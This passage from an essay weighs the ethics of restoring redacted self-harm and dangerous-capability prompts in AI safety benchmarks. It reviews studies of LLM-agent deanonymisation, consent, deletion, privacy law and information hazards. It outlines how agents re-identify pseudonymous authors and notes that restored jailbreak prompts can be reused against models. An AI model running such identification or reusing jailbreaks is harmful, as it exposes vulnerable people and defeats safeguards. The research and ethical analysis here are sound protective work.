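If participants did agree to raw release, Anthropic gave them more protection than it had promised, and its reply is a good answer to the charge that it broke its word. The reply is weaker on what participants expected, because someone can agree to publish an interview without expecting a stranger to identify them. Li notes that the full consent process isn't public, and that the interviewer assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Her matches came from a separate group, the scientists. For sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses,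 consistent with the choices participants make during the session.

In this case, the publisher says it never intended its redactions to make the rest of the dataset safe, though readers may assume that they do. Anthropic could at least point to an agreement with its participants in this dispute. A benchmark publisher who copied 60 posts from a self-harm forum could be in a much weaker position, because they probably have no agreement with anyone.

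### How often agents name the right person

Li had no answer key, so she could judge only whether a match was convincing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by starting with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who weren't anonymous because they linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The team summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to identify the person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was therefore 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

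The team also ran the agent on 33 scientists from the Anthropic interviews who had talked about their past research. It proposed names for 11 and refused or abstained for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. That is a precision of 82%, but it depends on the researchers' judgement because they had no list of participants to check against. Ko and colleagues also studied the scientists' interviews and identified six people. Nobody has published the names, so outsiders can't tell whether the three teams found the same people.

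For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a system in which a model summarises what each account's posts reveal about its owner, and a search tool shortlists the accounts with the most similar summaries. Another model picks the likeliest match, and the system then scores its confidence so that the attacker can drop weak guesses. The team gave it 987 LinkedIn profiles to match against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, it linked 45% of the profiles to the right account, compared with 0.1% for a version of the Netflix method.

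The system did much worse with less information. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. At 99% precision, they matched only 2.8% of users. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users whose two accounts mentioned one film in common, but 48% of those with ten or more. Someone who has written a single post is probably much safer than someone with a long history.

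In these tests everyone had a match to find. In a real search many people would have none, and any name that an agent gave for them would be wrong. Lermen and colleagues calculate the effect as follows:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match. Among those people, T is the share the attacker matches correctly, and M is the share the attacker matches to someone else. F is the share of people without a match for whom the attacker still produces a name. If T is 50%, M is 3% and F is 2%, then 94% of the names are right when everyone has a match, but only 70% are right when one person in ten has one. An attacker can avoid some of these errors by keeping only the most confident guesses. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of those who did, and 90% of the names it produced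 would be right.

The Hacker News result probably overstates the danger to people who are trying to hide. Users who link to their LinkedIn profiles have little reason to be careful about what else they reveal. The models may also have seen some of the forum posts during training, though the researchers argue that memory alone can't explain why the results improved when the models reasoned for longer.

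*AgentDoxx* gives a better idea of the risk to ordinary participants. Jianing Wen and Tianshi Li ran agents over all 1,250 Anthropic transcripts and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 people, or 3.4%. A model can repeat a mistake, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that a match is correct. Wen and Li therefore also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had identified themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best model set-ups correctly named 47% to 48% of these people. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest, probably because a professor's university, field and publications are easy to search and together fit only one person.

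Wen and Li found that light redaction often failed to prevent identification. They took 143 of the artificial interviews in which at least one model had named the right person, and masked names, places and similar terms with a standard tool. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. Instructing the models to protect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, the right name had already appeared in its search results, so anyone who keeps a log of those searches has the name too.

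Location data can identify people in the same way. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 people in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone location records around their real homes and workplaces. AI agents worked out each person's home and work addresses from the records, then searched directories, company websites and social media for someone who matched both. They named 18 of the 43 correctly and one incorrectly. The researchers had manually judged only 25 participants to be identifiable from public sources, and the agents named 72% of these. The average attempt cost $2.24 and ran for 17 minutes without supervision. A 2007 study named about 5% of drivers by looking up their home addresses in an online phone directory. The new rate may not hold elsewhere, because the sample was small and the agents could use a detailed Swiss register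 of buildings.

| Study | Starting material | Correct matches | How the researchers checked | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* | 24 scientists' interviews | 6, to a publication | Own reading | Under $0.50 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists' interviews | 9 | Own reading | $1 to $4 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 226 | Users' own LinkedIn links | $1 to $4 |
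| *AgentDoxx* | 1,250 interviews | 43 | Agreement between runs | Not stated |
| Thees and colleagues | 43 simulated location records | 18 | Participants' own details | $2.24 |

A skilled investigator could have followed most of these clues without AI. Lermen and colleagues argue that "practical obscurity" protected people, meaning that identifying them took too long to be worthwhile except for a few important targets. That protection is much weaker when AI can investigate each person for a few dollars.

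### What a link to a self-harm post exposes

These results support an argument against rebuilding the 60 forum posts from their links. A post's username leads to the author's other posts, which may mention a town, a course or an illness. An agent can then compare those details with public profiles. If only one person fits, the cry for help is no longer anonymous, and a relative, an employer or a stalker could use it against its author. Ko and colleagues make the same point about the AOL histories, where a name turns searches about health, debt or family crises into a record of one person's life.

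A researcher who wants only the text can stop at the first step, and some countries make it an offence to go further and re-identify people without permission. But anyone who later gets the rebuilt file could try to identify people from it. Removing the usernames wouldn't prevent this, because the words alone are often enough to find a post, as Reagle's results show.

Anyone can already follow the links, because the publisher left them in a public file beside a category that marks each post as self-harm. Someone who wanted to find the people who wrote the posts could use that file as a list. This is a strong reason not to blame the rebuilder for the whole risk. A researcher who opens the links, reads the posts and saves nothing adds very little to a danger that the publisher created and could reduce by removing the links.

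Saving the posts is harder to defend, mainly because it takes control away from their authors. If the dataset contains only a link, most people using it can no longer read a post once its author deletes it, but a copy on a researcher's computer remains. Ayers and colleagues object to quoting tweets in journals for much the same reason, since people may delete a post or make it private, but a published paper is permanent.

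A stored collection is also easier to misuse than scattered pages. A forum visitor has to look for each post among many others, while the rebuilt file holds the full text of all 60 under a label that describes their writers' distress. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, running an agent on every post would cost between $60 and $240. The file could leak, or a colleague could copy it for another project without knowing where the posts came from.

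How much the rebuilder adds to this depends on what the publisher had already done. Here the publisher had selected and labelled the posts, so the rebuilder mainly adds a lasting copy of the text. If the public rows had shown no harm category, restoring and labelling the posts would add much more.

Recovering deleted posts is the most intrusive form of rebuilding. A researcher who wants a complete benchmark has a reason to search archives for the roughly 28 posts whose links are probably dead, and Reagle's experience suggests some could be found there. But some people may have deleted their posts because they no longer wanted anyone to read them.

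It is difficult to say how many of the 60 authors someone could identify. The 84% figure from Ayers and colleagues, which would suggest about 50, can't simply be applied here because it is a rate for papers, and each post in the benchmark has to be found separately. It also depends on finding a tweet by searching for its words, whereas a working link leads straight to the post and a dead one may lead nowhere. Even when someone finds the account, it may not reveal who the person is. Many people on Twitter used their real names, but someone writing about self-harm has good reason to use a pseudonym or a throwaway account.

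None of these studies tested self-harm posts. If the other 32 links still work, the 3.4% rate from AgentDoxx would mean about one identifiable author, and the 67% rate for Hacker News users would mean about 21. Neither group is much like people in distress on a support forum, so the true number could lie outside that range. Identifying even one author would be serious, given what the post is about. A wrong match would also do harm, because it would attribute self-harm to someone who had never written about it.

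### How re-identification researchers limited harm

Re-identification researchers face a similar problem, because they can't show that an attack works without identifying someone. Most of these teams chose their subjects with this in mind. Lermen and colleagues used Hacker News accounts whose owners had already made their identities public, and didn't try to unmask any truly pseudonymous account there or on Reddit. Thees and colleagues got consent from all 43 participants, simulated their movements instead of tracking them, and kept the true identities on a separate system that the agents couldn't reach.

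None of the studies published the names of the people it had identified, and the teams that used AI agents withheld much of the material needed to copy the attack. Li described her method only in outline and released no prompts or tools. Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and the profiles they had collected, even though anyone could view the originals online. Thees and colleagues withheld their simulated records because these still pointed to real homes. Wen and Li have not released the artificial interviews or the answers, and plan to let other researchers run tests through a controlled service. Ko and colleagues left out the evidence that identified each person, since a reader could have used it to find the same name.

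Reagle went further and concealed which research reports he had tested. This spared their authors embarrassment and kept readers from using the reports to find the Reddit users quoted in them.

The teams' conduct is still open to criticism. The Anthropic participants had agreed to publication, but there is no sign that they agreed to let several teams try to identify them. Lermen and colleagues note in their defence that other researchers had already carried out a similar attack, which is a weak reason for repeating it on real people. AOL's users had agreed to even less, and Ko and colleagues identified ten of them about 20 years after the release. Most of the teams had approval or an exemption from an ethics board, but that doesn't mean the people concerned would have approved.

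Li and the Lermen team both argue that publishing their findings adds little risk because the tools are already widely available, and that the public needs a warning. These are reasonable grounds for describing the attack in general terms but not for releasing a working tool, which neither Li nor the Lermen team did.

Their caution makes the results harder to check. Outsiders can't confirm Li's six matches or rerun the Lermen team's agent, just as they can't rerun a benchmark with 120 missing prompts. Lermen and colleagues decided that reproducibility didn't justify the harm of releasing the data and code. A researcher who rebuilds redacted prompts could likewise publish a refusal rate without the posts behind it, or paraphrase the posts and check whether search engines still find the originals, as Reagle's more careful interviewees did. Keeping the restored posts private would protect their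 authors from most readers, but the researcher would still hold copies that the authors don't know about and can't delete.

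## Consent, public posts and data protection law

The people who wrote the 60 self-harm posts in the hypothetical benchmark put them where strangers could read them. Posting in public can mean several things, most of which fall well short of agreeing to appear in an AI safety dataset. Many researchers would still take it as permission to copy the posts. US research rules largely support this view, but European data protection law supports it much less.

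### What people agree to when they post

Making a post visible is a choice about who can read it, but users don't always make that choice knowingly. *The Catalog and the Hydrator* (Documenting the Now, 2017) quotes a survey in which 33% of Twitter users were unsure whether tweets were public by default (they were).

People who agree to take part in research are normally told who is doing the study and why, and have a chance to refuse. Twitter's privacy policy warned users that universities might analyse their tweets, but few people read such policies. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya, in *Privacy in Public?*, borrow the word "uncontract" for this arrangement, in which users accept data collection by signing up, without discussion.

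Someone might let a researcher read and count their posts but not want the words republished in a file that anyone can download. Participants in the Anthropic Interviewer study had agreed to both research and publication, but there was still a dispute about whether they had expected strangers to identify them.

Leaving a post online is weak evidence of what its author wants. The author may have forgotten the account, lost the password or died, and an author who doesn't know about a dataset has no reason to react to it. Deleting a post is much stronger evidence, because few people do it by accident.

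In the example, all 60 authors made their posts visible, and about 32 of the posts are still up. Nothing suggests that any of the authors agreed to have their posts studied or republished.

### The "already public" argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from a dispute about Facebook. In 2008 a team from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles released data from the profiles of about 1,700 students, a whole year group at a university that it didn't name. The team had removed the students' names. Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, describes how he worked out within days that the university was Harvard, using only the guide to the dataset and the team's public remarks. The lead researcher, Jason Kaufman, replied that the dataset contained "almost no information that isn't on Facebook". His defence had four steps:

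1. The students had chosen to show this information to other people.
2. The team recorded only what it could see on Facebook.
3. An observer in a public square may take notes on passers-by without asking them.
4. Anyone who wanted to misuse the information could get it from Facebook anyway.

Zimmer disputes the claim that the information was public. Facebook let students show a profile only to people at their own university, and the team had Harvard research assistants download the profiles. Something a student had shared only with Harvard could thus end up in a dataset for outsiders. The team conceded in its own guide that whether a profile counted as public depended on which assistant had looked at it. Zimmer's objection is a good one in the Facebook case, and it would apply to a forum that required readers to join, but it doesn't help people who post on a forum that anyone can read.

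He also rejects the comparison with a public square. An observer there notices only some of the people who happen to pass and can only guess at their age or background. The Facebook team collected a whole year group's profiles every year for four years, including home states, political views, sexual interests and friendships, and added official housing records. Rebuilding 60 scattered posts is a much smaller project, but it is also systematic, because the researcher goes directly to posts that someone has picked out as showing distress.

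Zimmer answers the point about misuse by arguing that privacy is about more than preventing harm. He favours the view that taking people's information out of its intended setting and putting it in a database affronts their dignity, even if nobody ever uses it against them. People who think only harm matters won't accept this, but they should still be concerned that someone might misuse a labelled collection.

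The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, gives a more general account of what goes wrong in such cases. She argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting it came from. Every setting has two kinds of norms. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal there, so a patient tells a doctor about an illness but not about their salary. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go next. The doctor can normally tell a specialist about the illness but not the patient's employer. On this theory, public places have norms too, so information that everyone can see may not be available for every use.

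Under contextual integrity, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on five things: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. In a self-harm post, a distressed person usually tells other forum members about themselves, hoping for support and under the forum's rules. When a researcher rebuilds the post for a benchmark, the subject and the words stay the same, but a stranger is now sending them to AI developers and their models, and nobody is offering the author support. By this standard, rebuilding the post breaches the forum's norms, even though the post was public.

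Under Nissenbaum's theory, a practice that breaches existing norms is presumed wrong unless it serves important values better than they do. The theory gives less help in deciding whether a practice meets that test. Forum members may also disagree about the norms. Some write partly so that outsiders will understand what they are going through.

The best case for using public posts rests on the benefits of the research as well as the posts' visibility. AI models now answer messages from people in distress, and invented prompts may be a poor test of those answers. A benchmark of real posts could protect people much like those who wrote them. Asking every author for consent is often impossible, and a dataset limited to those who reply would leave out the people who are hardest to reach. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya also give a simpler defence, though they don't think it settles the matter.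 It holds that social media users are independent adults who are consciously speaking to the world.

This argument strongly supports letting a research team read real posts. It gives weaker support for rebuilding redacted prompts, because the publisher has already built the benchmark and can often run the test itself. Rebuilding also lets an outsider check the result, and that extra benefit has to justify the intrusion.

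### What Twitter users thought

If the norms of a setting matter, it helps to know what people there expect. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya cite a survey of Twitter users that Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes ran in July 2016. Fiesler and Proferes recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, paid them $1.50 each and received 368 usable responses. Their main analysis covers the 268 respondents who mostly used a public account.

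Of these, 61% hadn't known that researchers sometimes study tweets, and 43% wrongly believed that researchers needed permission. When asked what the rule should be, 65% said researchers shouldn't be able to use tweets without permission. Yet only 21% were uncomfortable with the general idea of tweets being used in research, and 50% were comfortable. Many people who wanted to be asked would also have agreed: 53% said they would give permission for a tweet, 14% would refuse, and the rest said it would depend.

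The answers varied much more with the details of the study. The survey asked how people would feel about research on one of their own tweets in different circumstances. The table leaves out neutral answers.

| Circumstance | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers analyse it with millions of others | 21% | 53% |
| Researchers analyse it with a few dozen others | 47% | 29% |
| A paper quotes it anonymously | 26% | 48% |
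| A paper quotes it with the username | 56% | 22% |
| The user had deleted it | 64% | 16% |
| Nobody tells the user at all | 67% | 17% |

Rebuilding the forum posts would combine several of the least popular conditions. The group is small, nobody would tell the posters, and a researcher who wanted the complete set would have to look for posts that some posters had deleted. The subject is also far more sensitive than that of an average tweet.

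The figures are only a rough guide. Nearly all the respondents were in the US, and people who do online tasks for money may not be typical of Twitter users, let alone of people on a support forum. Before giving their views, respondents also read that most people whose tweets are used are never told. This was probably accurate, but it may have made secrecy seem more troubling. And, as Fiesler and Proferes stress, a majority preference doesn't settle an ethical question.

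### Deleted posts and the Hydrator

The Hydrator was a desktop program that rehydrated Twitter datasets without recovering deleted tweets. Documenting the Now, the archiving project that developed it, explains that a researcher loaded a list of tweet identifiers and logged in with their own Twitter account. The program then requested the tweets in batches, within Twitter's request limits, and saved the results on the researcher's computer.

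Those limits made large jobs slow but feasible. inkdroid's *On Forgetting*, a blog post that accompanied a list of 13.48 million tweets about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, estimates that retrieving them all would take about 7.8 days. Twitter accepted 180 requests every 15 minutes and returned up to 100 tweets for each, or up to 72,000 an hour.

If a user had deleted a tweet, closed their account or made it private, Twitter returned nothing for the tweet's identifier. The program worked without a list of deletions because it fetched every tweet afresh from Twitter, where the user still controlled it. Documenting the Now accepts that this makes exact reproduction impossible, but calls it "a feature not a bug" for users who may never have agreed to be studied. It was mainly concerned about protesters, who could be endangered by an old tweet.

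Even then, the protection was incomplete, because anyone who had downloaded a tweet before its deletion could keep the copy. inkdroid remarks that the US National Security Agency was unlikely to be deleting its copies. The same post acknowledges that people had published these messages on the open web and that keeping many copies protects a record from loss, but it tentatively favours letting users remove what they wrote.

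Following a source link to a forum works much like the Hydrator. If the author has deleted the post, the researcher gets an error page. If the researcher then finds a copy in an archive, the author's decision to delete the post no longer has any effect. Some archives remove pages on request, but the author would have to know that the copy exists. A researcher who reads an archived copy of a deleted post can no longer say that they read only what the author was still showing to the public.

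A dead link doesn't show why a post is gone, though. When Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya tried to retrieve samples of tweets they had collected about the 2020 US presidential election, only 54% were still accessible. Users had deleted about 22%, another 20% came from accounts that Twitter had suspended, and around 4% came from accounts that their owners had closed or made private. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya suggest treating deletion or a switch to private as an implied opt-out, which on their figures would cover a little over half of the missing tweets. If the 28 missing forum posts had disappeared for similar reasons, about 16 would be gone because of the author's actions and 12 because of the platform's. The researcher couldn't tell which were which, so the cautious course is to treat them all as withdrawn.

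*Balancing the Needs of Social Media Research* (Lenhart, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Americans who each had more than 25,000 followers. They knew that companies monitored their posts and expected little privacy, but still preferred researchers to respect deletions where reasonable. They deleted posts for reasons ranging from typing errors and revealed locations to ending a wave of abuse. Lenhart advises researchers to check whether a post still exists before they reproduce it, and asks platforms to disclose whether the user or the company removed it. That disclosure would show who removed the content behind the 28 dead links.

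### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Some safety prompts come from chatbot conversations, which people regard as more private than a forum. A bankruptcy in late 2026 shows how far the law can differ from that expectation. Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October and put its platform up for sale, along with its users' chats. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) that the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. California and 41 other jurisdictions objected to the sale.

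The chats are extremely intimate. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include sexual exchanges and conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists. The company stored them with profiles, IP addresses and, for some users, its own risk scores.

Users had reason to think that nobody else would see all this. In tests by two consumer groups, a therapist character promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The company told users in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information for money. But the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and thought it might allow the sale of at least some chats (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ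 raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The proposed deal also depended on a court order to transfer the chats without asking users for consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

The company answered that the chats would stay in the same setting. It denied that this was a sale to a data buyer in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026). The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had offered over $32 million and would keep the service running. Users' histories would move with the service so they could continue their conversations, but the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale and is due to hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

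This is a reasonable defence in Nissenbaum's terms, because a new owner running the same service is much closer to what users expected than a data broker would be. But it depends on what the buyer may do with the data later. According to Constantin, the states complained before the auction that nothing in the deal limited the buyer's use of the data or required it to honour deletion requests. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) relays a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that the court has ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale.

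If a benchmark's redacted prompts came from chats like these, a rebuilder couldn't claim that they were already public. A leak or a sale may make them obtainable, but the users never chose to show them to anyone. The case also shows why even a researcher's sincere promise to keep restored text private may fail, since an employer or company that later controls the files may not feel bound by it.

### Five harder cases

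Deletion matters most when the author is a private person. A politician has a weaker claim to have a deleted public statement forgotten, and projects that archive politicians' deleted tweets are useful. None of the 60 authors wrote as a public official, so researchers should not restore their deleted posts, even if this leaves the benchmark incomplete.

Someone who posted about self-harm may since have died, and a researcher usually can't find out without identifying them. An author who has died can't delete a post, so a working link isn't evidence of what they would want. Much of the law also stops protecting them, but the post may name relatives or describe a painful time for the family, and those people still have interests of their own. It therefore makes sense to treat every author as possibly alive and every post as possibly about someone else too.

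Minors present a similar problem, since a forum post rarely gives the writer's age. Someone who wrote about self-harm at 14 may feel very differently about the post at 25. If a post mentions school or parents in a way that suggests a child wrote it, a researcher rebuilding prompts has good reason to leave it out, and the child's choice to post publicly should count for little.

Some authors would want researchers to quote them by name. In the Twitter survey, 18% wanted a paper to credit their username and 58% didn't, and several people regarded their tweets as property that others were taking without payment. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya note that the people whom ethnographers study often don't want to be anonymous. An author who has written publicly about recovery and invited others to share the post has given something close to permission to republish it. But a researcher can't assume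 this of the other 59, and asking them could be upsetting, because they would learn that a stranger has been collecting old posts about self-harm.

A chat log may also become public through a lawsuit. Families suing AI companies over a relative's suicide have quoted chatbot conversations in their complaints, which anyone can read. The family has chosen to publish these extracts so that a court and the public can judge what the company did, and a researcher can fairly quote them when discussing the case. Copying them into a benchmark as test prompts is a different use, but a family that wants safer chatbots might welcome it, and a researcher can easily ask through its lawyer. A lawsuit doesn't by itself make chats public if one side only hands them to the other. In 2025, for example, a US judge ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations for their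 copyright case, under an order that keeps them confidential.

### Which laws apply to restored text

Most of the relevant laws don't stop a researcher from restoring a public post without naming anyone. The main exceptions are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's very similar version.

| Law | What it covers | Does it reach someone who restores a forum post without naming the author? |
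|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule | Federally supported research on living people | Usually not, if the post is public |
| GDPR | Almost any handling of data about an identifiable living person | Usually yes |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, section 171 | Re-identifying de-identified personal data | Probably not |
| California Civil Code, section 1798.148 | Re-identifying de-identified patient data | No |
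| Australia's 2016 bill | Re-identifying data published by federal agencies | No, and it never became law |

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on human-subjects research, applies when a researcher interacts with living people or uses private information that identifies them. Information counts as private if the person could reasonably expect that it wouldn't become public, as with a medical record. Posts on an open forum usually aren't private in this sense, though posts in a members-only support group might be. The rule also exempts the secondary use of identifiable information if it is publicly available, or if researchers record it without identifiers and don't contact or re-identify the people. Ethics boards therefore rarely examine studies of public posts, as Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya observe. Many companies and independent researchers aren't subject to the rule at all.

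The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person, even if that person has published it. A username can identify someone, and so can a sentence that a search engine will find. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that whether data without names is personal can depend on whether the organisation holding it can reasonably identify the person. This is little help to a rebuilder who has followed a link to the author's account, because they can probably identify the author. Deleting the username afterwards reduces the risk, but the text may still be personal data.

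A post about self-harm is also health data, one of the special categories that Article 9 forbids anyone to process unless an exception applies. One exception covers data the person has "manifestly made public". A post on an open forum may qualify, but courts read the exception narrowly. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice looked at whether the user had clearly chosen to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. In 2024 it held that a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event hadn't allowed Meta to process other data about his orientation. A rebuilder who relies on one public post should therefore not assume that the exception covers the author's other posts. The exception is even harder to invoke for a post its author has deleted.

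Another exception allows scientific research, if EU or national law provides for it and researchers apply safeguards such as collecting no more data than necessary. Under either exception, researchers also need a general legal ground for using the data, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the author's. They must normally tell the people whose data they use, but if that would take disproportionate effort, they can take other steps, such as publishing a notice about the project.

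Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. Removing one post from a group of 60 would rarely do either. The larger weakness is that an author who has never heard of the rebuilt file can't ask anyone to erase it. The GDPR also applies to researchers based in the EU, but to those elsewhere mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so an American who restores a few posts may not be covered.

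In the UK, section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. Data counts as de-identified if nobody can attribute it to a specific person "without more". Handling data that someone has unlawfully re-identified can also be an offence. The penalty is a fine. A researcher who restores a post's wording and keeps no username has probably not attributed it to anyone. A researcher who saves the username with the text is at greater legal risk, particularly if the username leads to a real name. The offence doesn't cover rebuilding a prompt that a researcher invented, because the prompt was never about a real person.

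The Act's defences include that the action was necessary to prevent crime, was required by law, or was justified in the public interest, or that the person who did it reasonably believed the person concerned would have consented. Academics and journalists have a further defence if they act with a view to publication and reasonably believe that the public interest justifies what they do. Section 172 protects people who test whether de-identification works, provided they reasonably believe the test is in the public interest, intend no damage or distress, and notify the regulator or the responsible organisation without undue delay, within 72 hours where feasible. These conditions suit the re-identification researchers discussed earlier much better than someone who wants a complete benchmark.

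California's narrower ban forbids anyone to re-identify de-identified information that came from patient records held by healthcare providers and certain other regulated bodies. It has exceptions for treatment, public health, research under the Common Rule and contracts to test the de-identification. A forum post is not a patient record, even if it reveals a lot about someone's health. The ban would matter if a benchmark included de-identified notes from a clinic and a researcher tried to work out whom they described.

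Australia's government proposed a broader offence after researchers found a flaw in data it had published. In 2016 its health department released a sample of medical billing records, and a team at the University of Melbourne showed that it could decrypt the doctors' ID numbers. The team reported the flaw privately, and the department withdrew the data. The government then introduced a bill to make it a crime to re-identify data published by federal agencies, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. The offence would have applied retrospectively from the day after the government announced it. Ministers could have exempted some researchers, but critics argued that the bill would deter people from looking for such flaws. The bill lapsed in 2019. In 2023 a government review proposed consulting on a narrower offence, limited to people who re-identify data maliciously.

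## What harm a restored prompt can add

The objection to restoring the 40 dangerous-capability prompts in the hypothetical benchmark is that someone could use them to hurt other people. Privacy law has little bearing on these prompts because they aren't about anyone. The 60 self-harm posts do raise privacy concerns, and reading them could also harm someone who is already at risk. In both cases, the danger depends on what the text contains and how much a restored copy adds to what people can already find.

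### Information hazards and marginal risk

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as harm that could come from spreading true information. If a model gives false instructions for making a weapon, they aren't an information hazard by this definition, though they could still injure anyone who tried them.

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by how the information causes harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known facts would be most useful for doing harm. An evocation hazard comes from the way a text is written, as when a vivid account sets off a state of mind that a dry one wouldn't. Much of the danger in a self-harm post is of this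 kind.

Calling a text an information hazard doesn't show that anyone should withhold it. Bostrom catalogues such hazards but doesn't try to estimate how common or serious the harms are. A decision about a particular prompt also needs an estimate of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already find or do. In the debate over AI models that anyone can download, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search.

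Researchers can measure marginal risk by giving one group of people the new tool and another only the internet, then comparing how well they do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an early test in which people with a 2023 chatbot found information about bioweapons at about the same rate as people without one. That result is weak evidence about today's models, but the method would suit restored prompts, though nobody seems to have tried it on them. Such tests are uncommon even for AI models. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven types of misuse and found that past studies hadn't clearly assessed marginal risk for most of them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

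The result also depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that companies choose different baselines, and that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk. This could also happen with a benchmark. The first researcher to post the 40 restored prompts adds some risk. The second can add the expert notes on the grounds that the text is already in circulation, and the third can add a model's answers for the same reason. Each step looks small compared with the one before, yet the final file is much more dangerous than the redacted one. A fairer comparison would measure every step against the publisher's redacted release.

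### A question, a procedure and an answer

Some dangerous-capability prompts contain only a request. From a one-line request for help making a well-known weapon, a reader learns little more than that the weapon exists. The prompt is in the benchmark to test whether a model refuses, and restoring it adds almost no harm. The exception is a question that names an unusual approach, because the approach itself may be useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

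Other prompts contain operational detail. The writer might set out most of a procedure and ask the model to correct it. Such a prompt is hazardous even if every model refuses to answer, because it gives the reader most of the procedure. Multiple-choice questions can have the same problem if the file includes the answer key, because each question and its correct option together state a fact.

A prompt paired with a model's answer may be even more dangerous than the prompt alone, because the answer may contain information the prompt lacks. But the answer may be wrong, and graders often check whether the model complied with the request, not whether its instructions would work. A reader gains most when an expert has marked the answer as correct, because the reader then has instructions and some assurance that they work.

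| What the restored text contains | Dangerous capabilities | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| A question only | Adds little, unless it names an unusual approach | Adds little information, but may upset a reader |
| Detail in the prompt | May add a lot, even if the model refuses | May describe a method that a reader could imitate |
| A prompt and a model's answer | Depends on whether the answer is correct and complete | A supportive answer may help a reader, but one that assists self-harm is dangerous |

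A restored question seems less dangerous than its answer. Anyone can put the question to a model, but a well-protected model will probably refuse, and someone able to get an answer from an unprotected one could usually have written the question without help. Restoring a jailbreak can do more harm because jailbreaks work through their wording. If a jailbreak prompt reliably gets past a model's safety training, people can reuse it, whatever its topic. The developer of a closed model can block a known jailbreak. But as Kapoor and colleagues point out, developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak for such a model could keep working indefinitely.

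Researchers can't tell from a harm category such as "chemical weapons" whether a redacted row contained a bare question or part of a procedure. They therefore can't know how dangerous a prompt is before restoring it, which is a reason to keep all 40 prompts off the internet until someone competent has read them.

### How WMDP left out its most dangerous questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows how a publisher can leave out dangerous text without ruining a test. The team wanted to measure what models know about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Most existing tests were private, which made it hard for outsiders to study the problem. But a public list of the most dangerous facts would have helped attackers, so the team wrote proxy questions instead.

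A proxy question covers something close to the dangerous knowledge, such as an earlier step, a neighbouring topic or one component of a larger system. A model that does badly on the proxies probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may answer questions about many separate facts correctly without being able to combine those facts into a plan.

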